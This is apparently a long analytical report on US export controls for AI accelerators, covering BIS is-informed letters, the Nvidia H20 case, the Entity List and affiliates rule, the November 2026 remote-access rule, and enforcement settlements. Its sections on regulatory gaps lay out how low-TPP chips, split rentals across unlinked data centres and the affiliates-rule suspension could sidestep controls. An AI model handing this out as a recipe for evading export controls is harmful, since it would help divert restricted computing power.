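Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. They can give it by telephone, but a signed notice must follow within two working days. The company must stop the specified shipments at once unless it has a licence. A published rule usually gives exporters more time. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive.

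Without a letter, the government has to prove that the seller knew where its chips were going to punish a violation of the supercomputer rule, perhaps using emails or the customer's questions. After a letter, it only has to show that the company received the notice and then shipped a specified product without a licence. BIS itself judges the risk, and can use intelligence that the seller has never seen.

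A letter binds only the company that receives it. A distributor in Singapore that already holds the same chips but has not heard from BIS is not subject to the letter's licence requirement, though it must still follow the ordinary rules. BIS can bind everyone by amending the EAR in the Federal Register, but then it has to publish its criteria. A letter also cannot extend US jurisdiction, so BIS could not use one to control a Canadian version of Chip A that no foreign direct product rule covers.

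The legal text refers to exports "to a certain end-user", but BIS has used letters to cover whole countries. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that exporting the A100 and H100 to China and Russia required licences because of the risk of military use. The letter also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100 in both speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. About six weeks later BIS published the first version of 3A090, which used the same two measures. A company would have trouble challenging such a letter as too broad, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

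### How the H20 missed every limit

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened 3A090 in October 2023. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. It performs half as many operations at 16 bits, which gives the same TPP. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the computing capacity switched off, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

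| Paragraph | What the H20 would have needed | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 | 2,368 |
| 3A090.a.2 | density of 5.92 | 2.9 |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 |
| 3A090.b.2 | density of 3.2 | 2.9 |

The chip would have fallen under b.1 if it had performed four trillion more operations per second, or under b.2 if its die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres.

Nvidia had cut the H20's computing speed to about 15 per cent of the H100's, but 3A090 set no limit on how fast a processor could read its memory or exchange data with other chips. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and both can exchange data with other chips at up to 900 gigabytes per second.

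Memory speed matters most when a language model is generating text. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights. A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so an H20 could generate at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user, and an H100 about 48. The H100 is much faster at training and at serving many users together, because in those tasks it can do more arithmetic with each weight it reads.

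BIS already had a limit on memory speed, but only for memory sold separately. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, since December 2024 paragraph 3A090.c has covered stacks of high-bandwidth memory that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which BIS believed included every stack then in production. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send such a stack to China by itself, but not to send an H20 with several attached.

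### The notice of April 2025

Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 the government told it that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China or any other D:5 country, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one. The requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China, which matches the wording of section 744.23(b).

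On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (2025), a Reuters report, also quoted a policy group that had called for restrictions. The group argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule, and that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably breached the rule too.

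The published figures cast doubt on the claim about DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. Together these reach about 137 petaflops at 32 bits and 2 at 64 bits, below the rule's thresholds of 200 and 100. The group could still be right if the whole installation was larger, or if the calculation includes a faster Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. Whether Tencent's machine met a threshold depends on how many H20s it had connected, because about 4,600 are enough. The letter avoided these questions by requiring a licence for every Chinese buyer, whatever the size of its machine.

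Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and on orders it had placed with suppliers. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, partly because the company could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one.

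AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308, a data centre chip it had also adapted for China, and expected a charge of up to $800 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls covered the two chips "and their equivalents". Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 per cent after the market closed, and AMD's fell 7.6 per cent.

As written, the rules now treated the H20 more strictly than a slightly faster chip. Section 744.23 let BIS review applications for 3A090.b chips case by case, but a chip below that entry's threshold generally faced a presumption of denial if it was bound for China. Nvidia could have raised the H20's TPP to 2,500 and qualified for the more lenient review.

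### Reversals since July 2025

The government reversed its position within about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced that they expected to receive licences for the H20 and MI308, and Fortune (2025) described the decision as part of a trade truce with China. In August they agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because US law forbids the government to charge fees for export licences.

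The letter had stopped a business worth billions of dollars a quarter, and granting licences did not restore it. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, and only about $50 million worth worldwide in the next. Chinese officials had meanwhile questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

BIS loosened its policy further in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's, falls within these limits. The revision also made memory bandwidth a criterion for AI processors in a published rule, nine months after BIS had used it in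 a letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an applicant to list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China and Russia. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips over the internet.

The most advanced chips remain off limits. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported in November that many members of Congress still considered the controls too weak, and that bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Such a law might not help with chips that need no licence.

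### Writing a letter for a photonic or analog chip

The H20 is the closest precedent for a novel accelerator because BIS restricted it without changing the thresholds, even though the chip was lawfully below them. BIS could do the same to Chip A, whose TPP at four bits is only 1,311. It could also restrict Chip C, the spiking chip, by naming the model, without anyone having to agree on how to count its operations.

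A model name is easy to change, however, which is presumably why the government also described the H20 by its bandwidth. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers in April 2025 that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of these figures:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two together

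BIS had turned to a letter because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the published thresholds. By August, within four months of the letter, Nvidia had apparently designed another chip for China to fit the letter's terms. According to Reuters, this chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, which suggests Nvidia was working to the same limit as Intel.

Memory bandwidth would be a reasonable measure for some photonic chips. Chip A's grid of 128 × 128 optical elements holds only 16,384 weights at a time, so the chip must keep fetching new weights to run a model with billions of them. A version useful for large language models would probably need fast memory, so a bandwidth limit might cover it.

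The same limit would miss Chip B, the analog in-memory chip, because its weights stay in the cells that do the multiplication. With a TPP of 2,000 at eight bits, Chip B performs 125 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. A conventional chip that used each weight only once would have to read 125 terabytes per second to match that rate, about 31 times the H20's bandwidth. Chip B may read almost nothing from outside memory, so its datasheet could list a very low bandwidth. A letter would therefore have to describe it by another measure, such as the number of weights it stores or how quickly it runs a standard model.

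BIS also has to find out that the chip exists and is worth restricting. The H20 was easy to notice because analysts had published its specifications and Nvidia was selling hundreds of thousands of them. Even so, the letter came more than a year after sales began. The government would know much less about Chip A. Exporters normally report the description, value and destination of a large shipment to the government, but not the chip's speed, so an official who noticed a thousand "optical processors" on their way to Shenzhen would still have to ask what they could do.

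Another problem is that if BIS writes to Chip A's maker, a second Californian company can go on selling a similar chip until it gets its own letter. BIS could deal with Nvidia and AMD almost simultaneously because so few American companies sold such products. With a dozen photonic start-ups, BIS would have to track each one's designs, and the first to receive a letter could lose its Chinese customers to the others. A letter would also hurt a start-up more than it hurt Nvidia, which earned about 90 per cent of its revenue that quarter from other products.

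### The policy statement on training AI models

BIS published its three guidance documents on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. They created no new licence requirements. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes them as setting new standards for what the industry should know about evasion and for the checks BIS expects.

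In the policy statement, BIS (2025) applied the existing catch-all rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence to the training of AI models. It concluded that access to advanced chips for training could enable such uses in D:5 countries and Macau, and identified activities that may need a licence:

- A company exports chips to a data centre provider that will train a model for a party with headquarters in one of these places.
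- A provider that already has the chips changes their use or user so that they train such a model.
- A US person supports the training, for example by providing a service under a contract.

In each case, the exporter or other party must know both about the training and that the model will serve a weapons programme or a military-intelligence use or user. A Chinese company's shopping assistant, for example, does not meet the second condition. BIS added that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they have not broken any rule.

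Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm, expected BIS to use the statement to bring cases based on awareness of a high probability. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, carried the stronger claim that the documents themselves "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. That seems to go too far for the policy statement. BIS wrote that training has the "potential" to support weapons programmes, which does not make it highly probable that a particular customer plans to use it that way. But a company that saw signs of military work would now find it harder to argue that it had not understood why they mattered.

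BIS's examples were chips in 3A090.a and computers that contain them, so the statement is aimed at chips with a high TPP. The underlying rules apply at any TPP and also cover running a trained model for a weapons programme, which BIS did not discuss in the statement. Chips A and B are better suited to running models than training them, because training usually needs more precise arithmetic than they provide.

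Support by US persons is the activity most relevant to novel accelerators, since the makers' engineers often work closely with early customers. If the Canadian maker of Chip A sent an American engineer to help a customer train a model that the engineer knew was for Chinese military intelligence, the engineer would need a licence. This applies even if the chip is outside US jurisdiction.

Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule does not include withdrawing any of the three documents, and none of the three was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS rescinded. The policy statement therefore probably still stands. It remains useful for smaller sites but matters less for large data centres with listed chips, where the new rule can require a licence for serving Chinese companies even when there is no sign of a military purpose.

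### Red flags for diversion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags to the older "Know Your Customer" list, along with seven checks for companies. Several flags describe signs of a shell company, such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, has almost no presence online, or gives a residential address for an order far too large for personal use. Others concern a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers, or a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not Chinese companies.

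The suggested checks include looking up when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, getting a written statement from the data centre, and visiting the site or using an outside auditor. BIS recommends extra care with data centres that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

The guidance refers throughout to chips and computers in the 3A090.a class. The seller of Chip A could use the same list of flags, but many of them would mean much less. A front company in Malaysia that buys H100s for a Chinese customer is hiding a violation. If it buys Chip A for an ordinary data centre in Shenzhen, there may be nothing unlawful to hide, because the Chinese customer could have ordered the chips directly. The flags matter for Chip A mainly when they suggest a weapons programme, a supercomputer or a company on the Entity List. One flag, an address close to a listed party's,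 applies equally to Chip A and the H100.

The 10-megawatt mark could also miss data centres that use unconventional hardware. If photonic chips needed a tenth of the energy for the same work, a data centre full of them could do the work of a conventional 10-megawatt site on 1 megawatt and attract no extra attention.

The November rule has made one of the flags incomplete. BIS warned about purchasers in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, where advanced chips then needed a licence, but exporters now generally need one for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries outside those groups. The remaining advice doesn't depend on the list of countries and probably still reflects what BIS expects.

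### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's chips

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, service or use an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A data centre can therefore break the rule by using chips it knows were involved in a violation, even if it had no part in that violation.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10) to People’s Republic of* (2025) applied this rule to Chinese chips that meet the limits of 3A090, and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that sending the design to the factory had probably required a licence, as had sending the finished chip back to the designer or seller. A licence could also be required if a company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation took part. Unless the companies had obtained these licences,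 the chips probably resulted from a violation. A violation is plausible for at least some 910Bs, because TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo's order.

BIS gave the public a reason to believe that a violation had occurred, which a foreign data centre would rarely have had on its own. Hughes Hubbard called the guidance the first of its kind and concluded that a data centre that wanted to comply would have to stop using the chips until it confirmed that the necessary licences existed. BIS allows one exception, for a company that obtains a chip only to test or analyse it.

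BIS's first announcement described the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation, but BIS soon replaced this wording with a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry objected and warned that companies that helped carry out the measures could break Chinese law. An operator with business in both countries could therefore face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

The November 2026 rule left the legal basis for the guidance in place. BIS's argument relies on the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

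The guidance depends on TPP more directly than the other two documents. If an unlisted Chinese company designed a photonic chip like Chip A, with a TPP of 1,311, BIS's presumption would not apply, and there might have been no violation. If Huawei designed the same chip and a foreign factory supplied it without the licence that the footnote 1 rule requires, General Prohibition 10 would apply to anyone who used the chip knowing this. But the guidance would give a data centre no reason to suspect a violation, because BIS presumes one only for chips that meet the limits of 3A090.

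## Listed chip designers, affiliates and overseas data centres, 2023 to 2026

Most of the organisations that received BIS's footnote 4 designation in October 2022 built or ran supercomputers. BIS then began applying the designation to AI chip designers, listing Cambricon, based in Beijing, in December 2022 and the GPU start-ups Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. A foreign factory that uses the specified American equipment now needs a licence to make chips for any of these companies, however slow the chips are.

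### Chip designers on the Entity List

The October 2023 listings named 13 organisations, counting the two companies' subsidiaries. BIS said it listed them because they developed advanced computing chips, which could provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance. It announced the listings on the same day as the current limits in 3A090.

The two companies' chips differed widely in performance. Biren's BR100, announced in 2022, could perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of more than 16,000, slightly above that of Nvidia's H100. Moore Threads' data centre card, the MTT S3000, performed about 15 trillion operations per second at 32 bits. Its TPP was about 490, less than a third of the lowest limit in 3A090. If BIS had relied on performance alone, a foundry could have kept making that chip for Moore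 Threads.

BIS restricted Moore Threads because of what the company was trying to develop, and did not have to wait for a chip that met the thresholds. This makes the case a useful precedent for restricting designers of novel accelerators.

In January 2025 BIS also listed Zhipu, which develops large language models, because it believed the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, citing work on large models and advanced chips for defence. It also added six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur that month, citing work on military supercomputers. In September it added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which designs memory and programmable chips.

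Biren said it would appeal to the US government, Moore Threads protested, and Zhipu and the Beijing Academy both said their listings had no basis in fact. Outsiders can't easily judge these disputes, because BIS publishes only a short reason for each listing and usually withholds the evidence.

The two GPU companies stayed in business after they were added to the Entity List. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan when it went public in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren went public in Hong Kong a month later. But a successful share sale is weak evidence of how much the export restrictions delayed their chips. Investors may have valued the companies partly because American controls had removed much of the foreign competition in China.

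### What a listed designer loses

A footnote 4 chip designer's largest loss is usually access to its foundry, because BIS generally reviews applications for licences to make the designer's chips under a presumption of denial.

A designer also needs software to lay out a chip and check that it will work. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest suppliers, are American, so a listed customer needs a licence for new versions and updates. It may be able to keep using its existing copies until the supplier's activation keys expire. The customer also needs a licence for American lasers, test equipment and server processors if its entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

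How much this hurts a designer depends on what it can replace. The designer of the spiking chip, Chip C, needs a 7 nm process. China's largest foundry, SMIC, can make chips of that class, but Huawei and other designers compete for its limited capacity. The designer of the analog in-memory chip, Chip B, needs only 28 nm silicon, which Chinese foundries have produced for years. The footnote 4 rule can also apply to a Chinese factory that uses American equipment, but US officials have few ways to find out what such a factory makes and for whom.

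The designer of Chip A, the photonic accelerator, might replace American layout software with a product from the Belgian company Luceda, if that product does not contain enough US content to fall under the EAR. Suitable lasers and optical modulators may be harder to find.

### Laboratories that work on new kinds of chip

The Entity List identifies organisations by name and address and has no category for the technology they work on, so exporters cannot filter it for photonic, analog or neuromorphic chips. They have to start from the customer's name and check its aliases, addresses and, where relevant, its parent institution.

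Some organisations on the list do research in these fields, although BIS listed them for other reasons. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, have published work on memristors, memory cells that can also do analog calculations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, listed in December 2024, has studied computing inside resistive memory. Engineers at Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics have worked on similar uses of magnetic memory.

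If one of these institutions ordered Chip A or Chip B for a laboratory experiment, the seller would probably need a licence, though any exclusion for EAR99 items could change that. It is less clear whether the seller would need one if a professor left to found a company and the company placed the order, because the company may have the same staff and designs but be a separate legal person that is not on the list.

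### Ownership and the affiliates rule

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until two years later. During that time, an exporter could treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate customer, as long as the listed parent was not a party to the sale and the exporter had resolved any red flags.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to end this delay. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same licence requirements as its listed owners if they own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The exporter adds together the stakes of different listed owners and, if the owners' entries differ, follows the strictest one. BIS took the 50 per cent test from the Treasury Department's financial sanctions.

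Suppose a photonic start-up in Hangzhou has three shareholders.

| Shareholder | Stake in the start-up | Stake that counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 40% | 40% | a listed chip designer owns 60% of it |
| Server maker | 15% | 15% | on the Entity List |
| Founders | 45% | 0% | not on any list |

The stakes that count under the rule total 55 per cent, so the rule covers the start-up. Because the chip designer owns more than half of the holding company, the rule treats the holding company as listed and counts its whole stake. The exporter does not multiply the percentages along the chain, which would attribute only 24 per cent of the start-up to the chip designer.

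If the chip designer reduced its share of the holding company to 45 per cent, none of the holding company's stake would count. The total would fall to 15 per cent, and the start-up would be outside the rule even though its own shareholders had not changed. A significant minority stake is still a red flag. If an exporter knows of a listed owner but cannot find out the size of that owner's stake, the exporter must apply for a licence unless an exception is available.

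BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a US-China trade truce in which China suspended its new controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. It did not consider the public comments on the original rule, leaving them for later rulemaking.

### What a start-up can do during the suspension

While the suspension lasts, the Hangzhou start-up can buy as an unlisted company, even though listed companies own 55 per cent of it. If it designed an all-28 nm version of Chip B, it could order the chip from TSMC and license design software from an American supplier. The foundry presumption would not apply to a process that old. The rules on weapons, military users and supercomputers would still apply to the start-up.

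A start-up could not simply buy chips on behalf of its listed shareholders. If one of them is a server maker with a footnote 4 designation, and TSMC knows that the chips will go into that company's servers, TSMC needs a licence. A start-up that sends everything it makes to a listed shareholder would also have trouble convincing a supplier that it was the real customer.

The short extension limits what the start-up can plan. A foundry often needs two or three months to make a batch of 28 nm chips, so an order placed in mid-December 2026 might be ready in March 2027. The rules in force on the day of shipment determine whether a licence is necessary, so if BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, TSMC could finish the chips and then be unable to ship them without one. The suspension is more useful for buying software or equipment that a supplier can deliver immediately.

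If engineers leave Biren and start a photonic chip company with their own money and no listed investor, the affiliates rule does not cover it, even when the rule is in force. BIS would have to learn about the company and list it by name, or find another rule that applies.

### Renting chips in another country

An Entity List entry restricts the supply of chips to a company, but for years it did little to restrict the company's use of chips over the internet. This was because the 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, left cloud computing outside the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also considered that letting someone use software on a server was not an export if the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

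A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent H100s in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. The November 2026 rule addresses this in section 744.24 of the EAR, which has been in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster describe four conditions for a licence requirement:

1. The item is in 3A090, except for the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph .c, or in 4A090 or a related entry such as 5A992.z. Associated software and technology also count.
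2. It will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain customers.
3. Those customers have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
4. The exporter knows this at the time of the transaction.

The controls can apply wherever the data centre is, as long as there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If a Californian company sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, the sale itself is none of these, so Chinese customers may still be able to rent capacity inside the United States.

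The rule's licence requirement concerns the hardware, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule in shorthand as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on cloud computing. The 2009 opinion still matters for chips outside the listed entries.

Congress has considered controlling the service more directly. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported that the House of Representatives had again passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act. The bill had bipartisan support, but industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving the US government such broad power over a cross-border service.

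### How much computing power the limit allows

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Together, 758 H100s exceed the limit of 12,000,000. At 32 to a rack, they fill 24 racks, a small part of a large modern data centre.

A customer that stays under the limit can still train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A customer with 757 of these chips, one below the limit, could in principle do the same amount of work in about five months. The limit slows down a Chinese company that relies on one foreign data centre, but does not prevent it from training a model of that size.

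Operators also have to decide whether to count customers' computing power separately or together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in one of the covered places, while Morrison Foerster describes a total for companies. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each customer has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have about 12.7 million. An operator that wants to be safe should use the combined figure.

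The limit also applies across data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. An operator that links 400 H100s in Singapore to 400 in Malaysia in this way and rents them all to Chinese companies exceeds the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves these customers from the rest.

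A Chinese company might instead rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. If their data centres are not linked, each stays below the limit. Training one model across all three would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the company could easily divide users' questions among them. An exporter to one provider may have no way of knowing about the other two.

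### Changes of use and existing customers

Under the EAR, a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country can count as a transfer. Section 744.24 relies on this to cover how a data centre operator later uses its chips. Suppose an operator in Thailand imports 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank, under the licence now required for Thailand. If the bank leaves and the operator rents all of them to a company in Shanghai, the new use needs a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

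The rule also covers foreign products that contain the chips, such as a server assembled in Taiwan with H100s, because an exporter that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the usual allowance for a small share of US content.

Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS reviews applications case by case.

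Sources differ somewhat on whether these older arrangements were lawful. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centres could legally provide computing power to Chinese technology companies until the government acted in November. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments as significant but "contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions favour operators that only sold computing capacity, but they would not protect a company that had obtained the chips by lying about who would own them.

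### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS excludes them because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar mentions the Singaporean company Sea and TikTok's local operations as possible beneficiaries.

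The exception depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips can usually run a recommender system or a language model. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, develops both. A data centre that rents ByteDance 2,000 H100s for video recommendations could therefore need a licence if the company later used them to train a chatbot. The operator can prohibit this in the contract, and it may notice from power use or network traffic that the work has changed. But cloud providers don't normally inspect their customers' programs, and some customers would refuse to let them.

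### Chips that the new rule does not cover

The first condition excludes most of the hardware that falls outside the performance limits. Chip A at four bits is not in 3A090, so a data centre in Malaysia could install 50,000 of these chips and rent them all to a company in Shenzhen. Together they would have about 65.5 million TPP, more than five times the limit. The seller would need no licence under section 744.24, even if it knew every detail of the arrangement.

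The table shows how many chips would exceed 12,000,000 TPP if the section covered them.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed | Does section 744.24 cover the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 5,100 | no |
| A, at 4 bits | about 1,311 | about 9,200 | no |
| B, all 28 nm | 2,000 | 6,001 | no, on the more natural reading of 3A090 |
| B, with 100 mm² of modern silicon | 2,000 | 6,001 | yes, if its maker sells it for data centres |
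| C | not agreed | cannot be worked out | unclear |

Even an ordinary chip such as the H20 can fall outside the controls. BIS's letter of April 2025 covers only D:5 countries and companies based there, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s to a Chinese company without a licence under the new section. BIS could close this gap with another letter, as it could for Chip A.

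If a data centre mixes chips, it is unclear whether "aggregate TPP" includes every processor that the customers can use or only chips in the listed entries. Suppose a data centre rents 700 H100s and 5,000 Chip As to Chinese customers. The H100s have about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, and the Chip As add about 6.6 million. If every processor counts, the total exceeds the limit and the H100s need a licence. If only listed chips count, the total stays below the limit however many Chip As the operator adds. A cautious exporter of H100s would ask about both kinds of chip, but the exporter of Chip A does not have to ask about either.

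An operator in Singapore that cannot get H100s under the new five-country licence requirement could still import Chip A. This gives makers of low-TPP hardware an advantage in some of the largest markets for overseas data centres, if their chips and software are good enough for customers to switch.

### Objections from companies and governments

The rule quickly disrupted sales of conventional chips. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) added that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according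 to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its figures.

Many operators have asked for clearer instructions. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar requests from Malaysian industry.

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), and some projects depend on Chinese customers. The trade minister nevertheless told operators to comply with the US chip rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements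 (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026).

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he would accept US conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. His statement mainly concerned manufacturing and does not exempt data centres from section 744.24. The EAR still apply to an H100 in Malaysia whether or not the Malaysian government agrees.

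Singapore was more cautious. Garekar reported that its ministries were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to the chips. The ministries also said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls.

One complaint is that the rule favours American cloud companies, because the five-country licence requirement does not apply to them if their suppliers file reports. The complaint is justified for chip purchases. But the exclusion does not cover section 744.24, so an American company still needs a licence for its data centre in Singapore to exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

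The rule's authorship has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Outside authorship may help explain why operators have found little practical guidance, though it does not make the rule invalid.

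BIS defends section 744.24 as a "logical extension" of existing controls, because exporters already needed a licence to send the same chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the deadline for existing data centres. An operator may therefore have to apply for a licence or drop its Chinese customers before it knows whether BIS will change the limit.

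## What enforcement shows about exporter knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Most of the rules that could still restrict a chip outside 3A090 depend on who the buyer is and what the seller knows. Three settlements since 2023 show how BIS enforces such rules. Seagate sold hard drives to Huawei, Cadence sold chip design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, and Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines to SMIC, China's largest foundry. None of these goods were AI accelerators, but the companies could have sold them to most other Chinese buyers without a licence, as the maker of Chip A, the photonic accelerator, can.

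| | Seagate | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Huawei foreign direct product rule | Entity List | Entity List |
| What the company knew | that the buyer was Huawei | staff knew the customer's name was an alias | that the buyer was SMIC |
| Value of the goods | $1.1 billion | $45.3 million | $126.3 million |
| First violation to penalty | 2 years 8 months | 9 years 10 months | 5 years 3 months |
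| Last sale or attempted sale to the listed buyer to penalty | 1 year 7 months | 4 years 11 months | 3 years 7 months |
| BIS penalty | $300 million | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |

Cadence also agreed to pay a separate criminal penalty.

### Seagate and the factory equipment

Seagate sold to Huawei openly and knew who its customer was. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement. The August 2020 version of the Huawei rule therefore applied if Seagate's factories used the specified American equipment.

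According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, Seagate mistakenly considered only the last stage of production in its own factories, although the rule covered the whole process. Seagate used a laser system to find tiny pits and bumps on its disks, and other machines to etch and deposit thin films. All of this equipment was a product of US technology, and BIS treats such equipment as essential if a factory uses it at any stage of production. A Canadian company that made Chip A would therefore probably need a licence to sell it to Huawei even if the only such equipment in its factory was a machine for inspecting wafers.

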